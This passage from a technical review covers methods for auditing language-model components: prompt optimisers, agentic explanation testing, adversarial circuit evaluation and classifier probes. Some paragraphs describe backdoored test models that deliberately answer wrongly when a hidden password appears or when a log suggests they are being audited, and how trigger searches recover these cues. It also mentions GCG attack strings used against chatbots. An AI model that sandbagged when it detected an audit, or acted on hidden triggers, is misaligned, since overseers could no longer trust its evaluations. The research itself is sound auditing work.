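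More runs help only if the optimiser can reach the trigger. EPO changes one token at a time, so it struggles when two tokens must change together. Thompson and colleagues give the example of a two-token word. Swapping in either half alone makes the text less natural and may not raise the activation, so the search discards the change.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, trained models to answer science questions wrongly when a password appeared. They used two search methods, EPO and GCG, to optimise prompts that made wrong answers more likely, then checked whether the prompts contained the password. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of its prompts and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. Part of a password has no effect on the answer, so nothing guides the search towards the rest.

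### Better optimisers

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, examined why these searches get stuck, using sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among the swaps that GCG proposed, those that raised the activation came almost evenly from all parts of the gradient's ranking. Tokens near the top accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, so the gradient helps, but it misses many good tokens, notably punctuation and formatting. On 50 mostly difficult features, prompts that began as model-generated text beat those that began as random tokens in 62% of comparisons. Even runs from the same starting prompt typically reached very different activations, with a median spread equal to 20% of the feature's highest activation in a dataset.

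ADAPT first builds several groups of prompts without using gradients, by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability and keeping the prompts that produce the highest activations. It then alternates between token swaps based on the gradient and swaps based on the language model's predictions. Each group keeps its own best prompts, so one early success cannot displace the prompts in other groups.

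Across 486 features from six layers, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, which only adds likely tokens, on 84.0%. Among the older methods, GCG did best in early layers, while BEAST did slightly better than GCG in the last ones. An auditor who can run only two simple searches might therefore choose GCG and BEAST, because each often succeeds where the other fails.

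Graham and colleagues extended EPO with other models so that it can change several tokens at once, which EPO alone cannot do. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o receives the current prompts every 50 rounds and proposes variations. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random others, and has a second language model rewrite the rest.

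The comparison covered 102 features in Gemma 2 2B and counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. EPO-Inpainting beat ordinary EPO on 60% of features, and EPO-Assist beat it on 57%. All three EPO methods beat the strongest dataset examples on about 95% of features or more. The best EPO-Inpainting prompts averaged 3.8 times the highest activation recorded in the dataset. GPT-4o alone, given the dataset examples and a description of the feature, averaged only 0.45 times that value.

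EPO beat GCG on 92% of features in Graham and colleagues' comparison, whereas Cardoso and colleagues found GCG ahead on 63%. The results differ partly because Graham and colleagues imposed cross-entropy limits that exclude most GCG prompts, while Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency and credited GCG with the best of six independent prompts. The comparison without a fluency limit is more relevant to an auditor who wants to know whether a component can respond at all.

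*ContextBench* also contains evidence that the choice of target matters as much as the optimiser. One of its models answered wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO failed to find such logs when it optimised the model's answers. The researchers then trained a classifier probe to detect the trigger in the model's internal state and optimised the direction the probe found. The resulting prompts made the model answer wrongly nearly 100% of the time. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor would not normally have. Still, the result suggests that an internal component can give the search a much clearer signal than the output.

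### Agents that write test inputs

A language model can also propose inputs in plain language, look at the activations and try again. In *SAGE*, a system by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), copies of GPT-5 first read the ten texts that most activate a feature and suggest four explanations. They then write a text to test each explanation, measure the activation, and either accept, revise or reject the explanation or test it again with different text. One feature in Qwen3-4B had been described as responding to negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed the description to "can't".

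Han and colleagues measured how reliably new text written from a feature's explanation activated that feature. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, their system scored 0.67 and the existing descriptions scored 0.12. Across 12 layers in three models, with ten features per layer, their system scored between 0.23 and 0.97. At the low end, text written from even a tested explanation usually failed to activate the feature, so an agent's failure to activate a component is weak evidence that no input can activate it.

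In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an agent write 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar texts that should not. The agent uses the results to revise its explanation of the feature over several rounds. One feature that seemed to concern technical knowledge turned out to respond mainly to informal French. A revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look, because each original explanation competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time.

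The 12 contrasting texts are useful to an auditor regardless of the ranking, because they show which change in wording switches the component off. But both systems usually start from texts that already activate the component, and if it stayed inactive throughout the survey, there are no such texts to start from. EPO-Assist avoids this problem because its optimiser finds prompts and passes them to the language model.

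The auditor can also get ideas for inputs from the component's effect on the output, which is measurable even if no known input activates the component. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) applies this to 1,850 features in Gemma-2 2B that had never activated on a public dataset. For each feature, the researchers identified the tokens it makes more or less likely. Google's Gemini model wrote 150 sentences based on descriptions of those effects, and the researchers added 1,450 random combinations of the tokens.

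The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9.1% of those in the neuron layers. Of the features they activated, 73% responded to just two tokens, the start-of-text marker followed by one of the identified tokens. Gemini's sentences activated only 12%. Much of the apparent inactivity in the residual stream therefore arose because the dataset lacked inputs that activate these features. Some of the features may respond to a token's position at the start of the text, as do some of the neurons that Voita and colleagues studied. The auditor can check this by putting the same token later in a sentence.

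This result suggests first testing each token on its own, which takes little compute. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) points out that researchers can test every individual token but not every longer sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000, trying every token after the start marker means processing only 100,000 tokens, and it is enough to rule out any one-token trigger at that position.

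### Cost and coverage compared with a dataset

A survey of a dataset measures every component at once, so the time it takes hardly depends on how many components the auditor cares about. A search has to start again for each component. An EPO run took Thompson and colleagues about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, and Shabalin and colleagues needed about five minutes per feature. The four methods that Cardoso and colleagues compared took about 80 seconds on a smaller model.

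One EPO run tests 300 × 256 = 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens, or about 0.92 million tokens, in addition to the gradient calculations. Thompson and colleagues compared their results for the "example" neuron with a scan of 500 million tokens, about as many as 540 runs process. At ten runs per component, a single scan processes fewer tokens than the searches once the auditor has more than about 54 components to examine. Dewulf and colleagues counted about 5,630 dead neurons in Rnj-1. Searching for triggers for all of them, at ten 80-second runs each, would take 52 days on one processor. It would take longer in practice because Rnj-1 is larger than the model on which the 80-second runs were timed. Searches therefore suit a short list of the components that matter most.

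The search covers inputs that the dataset lacks. At a cross-entropy of about 4, roughly that of ordinary text, EPO activated the "example" neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than anything in the 500 million tokens. Thompson and colleagues also chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and looked for prompts that pushed the residual stream along them. EPO beat a scan of 100 million tokens when it could use any prompt, but the scan did slightly better when they allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6.

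Some newer methods generate whole texts instead of editing a prompt token by token. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) introduces one called MAEM, which produces sample texts for a given direction. For 92% of directions, a single sample scored higher than the best passage in a 10-million-token collection. On 64 directions, the best of eight samples scored well above the results of GCG and EPO. That comparison somewhat favours MAEM, because GCG and EPO optimised a slightly different score from the one used to judge them.

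A dataset scan also samples the component's behaviour on natural text, including its weak and moderate responses. An optimiser searches for extreme activations and may return many versions of the same trigger. For the "example" neuron, a scan would give a better idea of which unrelated prompts produce activations below 5.

### Whether a response to gibberish matters

Without a fluency penalty, the prompt that activates a component most strongly is often a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and several languages. In the experiments with MAEM, GCG's prompts had an average cross-entropy of 13.2, about the same as random tokens, while EPO's averaged 4.9.

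A nonsense string that reliably activates the component is as strong evidence as a fluent one against the claim that no input can activate it. Nonsense strings can also matter in practice, because an attacker can paste one into a chatbot as easily as a sentence. Zou and colleagues designed GCG to find attack strings, and the strings it found usually made no sense.

The same prompt is weaker evidence about what the component does in normal use. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) found that optimised prompts consist of tokens that are rare in ordinary text, and that small classifiers could distinguish them from natural prompts using only the model's internal states. The component may therefore be reacting to a state that training did little to shape. Graham and colleagues prefer fluent prompts for this reason, and because they are more likely to come up in real use and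 harder for a filter to catch.

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty improves the search itself. They added penalties of four sizes to GCG on 50 mostly difficult features, and the larger penalties led to lower activations. Three people, one of them an author, then rated how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed each feature's known pattern. A moderate penalty did not noticeably improve the ratings. Activation strength was a better guide to the ratings, with a correlation of 0.65. Prompts that exceeded the dataset's highest activation were nearly always understandable, however odd they looked. The raters had known patterns to compare these prompts with, but they would have none for a component that has never activated.

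Fluent text can also mislead. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features in Gemma-3-12B that seem to respond to reasoning. Inserting a few tokens into text without reasoning raised their average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. The median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so the match was much worse for a typical input. Even so, some of these features evidently respond to words that often accompany reasoning.

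It is therefore better to record a prompt's fluency than to require it. The auditor can search first without a penalty for disfluency, to learn whether the component responds at all, and then with several penalties, to see how natural a prompt can become before the response disappears. To find which parts of a strange prompt matter, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token and recorded how far the activation fell. If only two or three tokens matter, the auditor can put them into ordinary sentences and measure the component again.

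## Searching for inputs that break an account of what a component does

Once an auditor knows some inputs that activate a component, the auditor proposes an account of what the component does. The account may be a description, such as "this neuron responds to days of the week", or a circuit, which implies that the other components hardly matter for the task. The auditor then searches for inputs on which the account fails. If the neuron also fires on something else, or the model's answer depends on a head outside the circuit, the account has left out a function.

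Researchers usually score an account by its average success over many inputs. The average can be high even if the account fails badly on a few inputs, and a hidden capability may appear only on those few.

### Three circuits and their worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full models, rather than relying only on averages.

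In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small must complete "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" with "Tiffany". Some heads in the circuit detect that "Sean" appears twice, others reduce attention to the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. In the greater-than task, the same model must complete "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a two-digit number above 94. In the docstring task, a four-layer attention-only model must predict the next parameter name in a Python function's partial list of parameter descriptions.

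For each task input, the researchers ran the full model and recorded the probability it gave to every possible next token. They then ran the model again, replacing everything outside the circuit with activity from another input. They made the replacement connection by connection, so a component could send its true output to one later component and a replaced output to another. If the circuit includes everything that matters, the two runs should give similar probabilities. The researchers measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

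D = Σₜ M(t) log [M(t) / C(t)],

where M(t) and C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t. The divergence is zero if all the probabilities match. If the model gives "Tiffany" 90% and "them" 10%, and the circuit gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.9 log 9 − 0.1 log 9, or about 1.76 with natural logarithms.

The researchers paired each of 1,000 task inputs with each of 1,000 replacement inputs, for one million pairs per task. They also calculated how many samples an auditor needs to bound the worst cases.

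| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The greater-than circuit held up best. Even on its ten worst pairs, its most likely answer matched the model's. These pairs combined a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, with a replacement year ending in 01, which leaves almost all of them. This contrast explains the divergence, which therefore does not suggest a missing function.

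Seven of the ten worst docstring pairs had the same replacement input, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit predicted "file", although the actual function had no such parameter. Components outside the circuit evidently carried information about parameter names, and the researchers suggest that some of these components may activate only on certain inputs.

On eight of the ten worst indirect-object pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them" instead of the correct name. On the other two, it still ranked the correct name first, despite a divergence above 13. That is surprisingly large for two runs with the same top answer, so the divergence figures are safer for ranking inputs than for judging how wrong the circuit is.

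The researchers sampled these inputs from fixed templates, with only eight objects in the indirect-object task. They expect worse failures on less familiar inputs, such as a sentence in which Mary secretly plans to give someone an atomic bomb. An auditor could search for such inputs by optimising for high divergence, as in a search on a single neuron.

### The romantic-object hypothesis

Many of the indirect-object sentences on which the circuit did worst were about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso guess that some components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but activate when a romantic object appears. If so, the circuit leaves out a function that averaging over all objects would mostly hide.

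The ten worst pairs are weak evidence for this guess. Six involve a kiss or a necklace, but the other four, including the worst, involve a basketball. Gender is another possible explanation, since in all ten pairs someone with a typically male name gives something to someone with a typically female name, and the replacement sentence contains only typically male names. A breakdown of the full sample by object does show especially poor results for "kiss" and "necklace", though results were also poor for some other objects and combinations of object and place.

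To test the guess, an auditor could write sentences that differ only in the object, using many romantic and unromantic objects and varying the names separately. The auditor would then measure the output of each component outside the circuit. If the guess is right, some components will add almost nothing when the object is a snack and much more when it is a kiss. Adding those components back to the circuit should reduce the divergence on romantic sentences and hardly change it on others. If the components are equally active for every object, they are not dormant, even if they affect the answer.

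In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran part of such a test while studying GPT-2 small's mistakes. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts. When the researchers set everything outside the published circuit to its average value, the circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Little of this gap is explained by the fact that errors tend to be close calls, which are easier to tip the other way. When the researchers compared errors with equally close correct answers, the circuit still matched the model on 94.9% of the correct ones.

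They then looked for the missing components among 3,574 possible additions, each one head at one position in the text. On new prompts, the 63 additions they selected raised agreement on the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on its correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. With random additions of the same structure, agreement on the errors reached at most 41.3%.

With the added heads, the circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original circuit had missed. On these prompts, the researchers replaced only the information that the added heads took from the object word with what the heads would have taken from "snack". The circuit then chose the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the test but kept the change from affecting the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. Much of the object word's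 influence therefore passes through heads that were already in the circuit.

Components outside the circuit can thus let the object influence which name the model chooses, as the romantic-object guess requires. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare romantic objects with others. They also did not check whether the added heads are inactive for most objects, so the dormancy part of the guess remains untested. Their prompts were ones that the model gets wrong, whereas the model answered correctly on all ten of the worst pairs in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*.

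### Whether the ablation causes the divergence

A circuit can diverge from the model because the circuit is incomplete or because the replaced activity interferes with it. The predictions of "file" show how interference can happen, since the replacement removed information about the real function and inserted information about a different one.

The designers of the three circuits had limited this interference by choosing replacement inputs that closely matched the task inputs. In the indirect-object task, for example, the two sentences had the same object and place. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any combination of objects and places. They argue that replacing this information should do no harm if the published explanation is correct, because under that explanation the model finds the right name without using the object or place. They add that the task does not require this information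 and that all the inputs still follow the same template.

They also repeated the test with matched inputs:

| Circuit | Mean, any pair | Mean, matched pairs | Maximum, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5.15 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The mismatch therefore caused most of the average divergence, and almost all of it for the greater-than circuit. The indirect-object and docstring circuits still failed badly on some matched pairs, so mismatched objects, places or function definitions cannot explain all their failures.

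The matched pairs also help separate romance from gender. Eight of the ten worst indirect-object pairs involve a kiss, a necklace or a ring, although only three of the eight possible objects are romantic. The recipients now include both men and women. Because the replacement sentence has the same object, the missing components' contribution must also depend on something that differs between the sentences, most likely the names.

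*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem "context distortion". The components in a circuit still compute normally, but they now receive some signals from elsewhere. A circuit may score well because it works with those signals, even if it matches the intact model poorly.

To see how much this matters, the researchers swapped components in and out of known circuits to make pairs of equal size. They then counted how often the usual score, based on KL divergence, favoured the circuit that did worse on new prompts. For most tasks, "worse" meant agreeing less often with the intact model's answers, and for greater-than it meant less often giving a year later than the starting year. On greater-than, the score favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other inputs and in 53.4% when they were zeros. But zeros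 did better than averages when the researchers compared the published indirect-object circuit with altered versions. The score then favoured the worse circuit in 3.9% of pairs with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

The researchers then restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 cases where the score persistently ranked the worse circuit higher. This reversed the ranking in 96 of them. The result is strong evidence that replaced signals can cause wrong rankings. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers chose the cases. Their measure of which circuit is better also relies on activity from other inputs, so it may be partly distorted in the same way.

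An auditor who finds a bad input should therefore repeat the test with many replacement inputs and more than one kind of ablation. The finding that the circuit fails to reproduce GPT-2's errors holds up under this check. Zhang and colleagues found that the circuit's agreement with GPT-2 was much lower on errors than on correct answers, whether they replaced the ablated activity with averages, activity from other inputs or constants optimised to match the model. The gap ranged from 50 to 90 percentage points.

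### Components with more than one function

An account of a component can be correct but incomplete, because many components do several jobs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. All ten features were closely related for only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two tasks. The researchers confirmed one head's double role by ablation, without relying on the autoencoder. The evidence for the other heads is less direct, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed what some heads' features have in common.

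*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) finds lower figures by inspecting the weights for 20 known relations in four categories: algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation. Among heads with at least one of these relations, 38% in GPT-2 XL, 20% in Pythia 12B and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B had relations from more than one category. These shares are probably underestimates, because the method cannot detect functions outside its list and does not count heads with several functions in only one category.

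Some components combine functions in ways that would be hard to guess. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that increments items in a sequence and also helps to complete acronyms. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that measures the width of a line of text by counting characters since the last line break, and also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". Testing this head only on documents with different line widths could confirm that it measures width without revealing that it also links the tokens of a year.

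The head may also be the wrong unit to describe. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studies transformers trained on a task made up of several independent calculations. The models store the results in separate directions but do not necessarily use a separate head for each calculation. The results depend on the heads' combined contribution, so an auditor who describes one head at a time may find no simple account of any of them.

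### Counterexamples to written explanations

A written explanation of a neuron can fail by predicting activations that do not occur or by leaving out inputs that activate the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counted both kinds of failure in explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. It sampled 300 explanations from the top 0.6%, ranked by how well GPT-4 could use them to predict the neurons' activity.

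To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fit a neuron's explanation, and checked whether the neuron fired on them. To find missed activations, they searched a large body of text for words the neuron fired on, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. On average, neurons fired on 64% of the words that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered 50% of the words the neurons fired on. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

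These explanations had scored well because GPT-4's test used only ten texts per neuron, five with very strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose an explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. Only a text containing "2001" can expose the mistake. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

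Missed activations matter more than false alarms to an auditor looking for hidden capabilities, because each may point to an unknown function. They are also harder to find. An explanation suggests where to look for false alarms, but a missed activation could occur on any other input, and Huang and colleagues could count only those in their text collection. The true coverage of the explanations may therefore be lower than 50%.

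A good test must also detect explanations that are too general, such as "animals" for a neuron that responds only to dogs, and explanations that are too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes checking whether a scoring method detects each kind of failure.

More recent work chooses the test sentences adversarially. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that closely resemble those that activate a feature but do not activate it themselves. These are better at exposing explanations that are too broad. For example, a sentence about Thursday can show whether a feature detects all days of the week or only Wednesday, but a sentence about cooking is of little use for this.

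*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* searches for both kinds of counterexample. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text. The token insertions described earlier noticeably activated between 45% and 90% of these features. For 248 of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what the feature detected, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that value.

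The search ran for up to ten rounds per feature and found both kinds of counterexample for all 248. Many features responded to set phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The features therefore do not detect reasoning under the study's strict definition, which requires a feature to respond to reasoning regardless of wording. But a thorough search might break almost any short description. Without a feature known to detect reasoning, it is unclear whether any such feature could pass the test.

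### Using an account to predict the model's output

An auditor can test an account by using it to construct an input that should change the model's answer in a particular way. If the answer changes that way, the account has passed a harder test than describing past activations. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this with accounts written as logical formulas, which combined labelled concepts such as "water" and "blue" using AND, OR and NOT. They scored each formula by its overlap with the neuron, which is the number of places where the formula is true and the neuron is active, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.

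For one neuron in an image classifier, "water" scored 0.14, "water OR river" scored 0.15, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" scored 0.16. The highest-scoring formula suggested that the neuron detects water that is not blue. The neuron also contributed strongly to the label "swimming hole". Mu and Andreas therefore coloured the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole, and the classifier changed its answer to "grotto". Several other classifiers trained on the same images made the same mistake.

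Formulas can also reveal unrelated functions. Of 128 neurons the researchers inspected, 31% responded to some unrelated concepts. One neuron that contributed to the label "clean room" also detected ice and igloos. When the researchers pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the classifier's output changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Other classifiers' outputs did not change this way, so the effect was specific to that network.

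The method also worked on a language model that classified whether one sentence follows from another. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", and made the model more likely to output "contradiction". The model correctly classified "The ladies are cooking" as following from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model output "contradiction", although the two sentences are compatible.

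These examples show that an account can be useful even when it leaves most of the neuron's behaviour unexplained, as an overlap of 0.16 does. But Mu and Andreas chose the examples by hand and do not report how often such predictions fail. In the language model, they also studied only neurons active on at least 5% of the sentence pairs. To apply the method to a neuron with a rare trigger, an auditor would first have to collect enough inputs that activate it and label them with concepts that include the trigger.

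## Reading out information that a component holds but the model does not express

A component may hold information that never reaches the model's output. An auditor can look for it by training a classifier probe on the component's states. Suppose a model answers "I don't know" when asked whether a chemical is toxic. If a probe can tell toxic chemicals from harmless ones using only the output of one attention head, the head may carry information that the answer leaves out.

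### Training a probe and reading its accuracy

The auditor labels each input with the property of interest and records the component's state at a fixed position, often the last token of the prompt. The network's own weights stay fixed while the probe learns. For a property that is either present or absent, a linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the component's state, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and p is the predicted probability that the property is present. If w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the state (2, 1) gives a sum of 2 and a probability of 88%, while the state (0, 1) gives a sum of −2 and a probability of 12%. A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network.

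Accuracy means little without a baseline. If 900 of 1,000 test chemicals are harmless, a rule that labels every chemical harmless is right 90% of the time. A probe with 92% accuracy classifies only 20 more chemicals correctly than this majority-class baseline, and it may have missed 80 of the 100 toxic ones. On a test set with 500 of each, the same accuracy would be well above the baseline of 50%.

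Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a stricter baseline called the floor, which is the accuracy a classifier can reach from simple features of the input alone. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the whole input. The probe's score then becomes

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

One published probe, trained on comparisons of numbers to tell true statements from false ones, scored 97% on statements about Spanish translations. A classifier given only the wording scored 49%, so the probe closed 94% (0.48 / 0.51) of the gap between that score and perfect accuracy. Other probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal states of Llama-2-Chat with 94% to 98% accuracy. Predictions from the wording of the conversations alone were 92% to 98% accurate, so the probes' accuracy is no evidence that the model represents these attributes.

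A probe also needs states that vary across inputs. If a neuron outputs zero on every input, a probe on its output can do no better than the majority-class baseline. The auditor can instead probe the neuron's value before the threshold, or the residual stream that the neuron reads.

### Information that the network never uses

A probe can recover information that the model does not use in its computation. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to compute the remainder when a² + b is divided by 113. The task does not require b², but linear and nonlinear probes recovered it with 100% accuracy, because the model's state identifies b and a probe can learn which square goes with each value.

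One way to check whether the model uses the information is to remove it and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues describe a method called amnesic probing, which in its simplest form deletes the part of the state that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w.

With the weights above, the state (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 1.6), and its weighted sum with w is zero. If the model's answers stay the same, it may still be using another copy of the information. If they change, the deletion may have removed more than the auditor intended. When Lepori and colleagues erased everything that linearly predicted b², the model's accuracy fell, because the erasure also destroyed information about b.

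Even when a probe's direction affects behaviour, the features that contribute most to the probe may not be the ones that most influence the model's answers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was instructed to judge statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's state into features. Ablating features that ranked highly both for the probe and for their influence on the answer flipped 13% to 27% of answers. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. The contrast was weaker when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0% of answers flipped respectively.

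### Information in a form the probe cannot read

A probe can also miss information that a component holds. A clear example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs, and each move can flip some of the opponent's discs to the other colour. When researchers trained linear probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty, accuracy levelled off at about 75%, compared with 61.8% for always guessing the most common content of a square at that stage of the game. Nonlinear probes reached more than 98%, so the network seemed to store the board in a nonlinear form.

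In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it was, and accuracy rose to 99.6%.

The choice of labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for a disc of the player to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The disc is black when tm = 1 and white when tm = −1. If the network stores t and m along separate directions, a linear probe can compute only sums of the form αt + βm + b. To detect black discs, the sum must be positive when t and m are both 1 and when both are −1. Those two sums add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The sum must also be negative in the two cases where t and m differ. Those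 sums also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. Since b can't be both, no linear probe can detect black discs from these two directions.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the model uses this encoding. They pushed the internal state along the probe's directions to change the content of a square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. When they changed a piece's colour, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the push to 0.10 with it.

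An auditor who had tried only the black-and-white linear probe would have badly underestimated how much information the network held about the board. A nonlinear probe would have avoided this mistake, but it is more likely to learn the task itself.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. ELMo was not trained on these random tags, so a probe can predict them accurately only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

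| Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Shrinking the probe restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

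Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

Control accuracy depends on the states being probed as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it fell substantially when the states came from a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task can be trivial and unlike natural language, since a lookup table with no learned weights can solve it for every word in the training data.

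*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. This limit is more serious for an auditor. A probe can memorise the random labels of words because words recur. If every prompt in the data is unique, no probe can predict the random label of a new prompt, so control accuracy stays at chance however powerful the probe is. Garg's floor is a more useful check for properties of whole prompts.

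### Circuit probing

Lepori and colleagues designed circuit probing to find the weights that compute a quantity, instead of any trace from which a classifier could work it out. The auditor first proposes a quantity that the model might compute, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and chooses one attention or neuron layer. The method then works as follows:

1. Freeze the model's weights and give each neuron in the layer a switch. In an attention layer, a "neuron" here means one column of a weight matrix. The set of switches is called a mask.
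2. Train the mask so that the layer's output points in similar directions for inputs with the same value of the quantity, and in different directions for inputs with different values. A penalty on the number of open switches keeps the selected subnetwork small.
3. Store one output vector for each value, and classify new inputs by the stored vector nearest to their own output. High accuracy suggests that the subnetwork computes the quantity.
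4. Reverse the mask, so that it removes the subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model intact. If the model's behaviour changes as predicted, and removing random subnetworks of the same size has no such effect, the subnetwork plays a causal role.

On the model trained to compute a² + b, circuit probing recovered the unused b² with only 54.9% accuracy. Chance is about 50%, because two values of b usually share the same b² and the classifier has already seen one of them. Accuracy for a² passed 90% before training epoch 10,000, but the model did not reach near-perfect accuracy on new problems until epoch 17,500. The model had therefore largely learned to compute a² internally well before its answers showed it.

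The ablation in step 4 is informative only if step 3 has succeeded. Removing the subnetwork selected for b² also destroyed the model's performance, even though that subnetwork did not compute b². Because the mask is trained, it may also create an effect that the intact model does not have.

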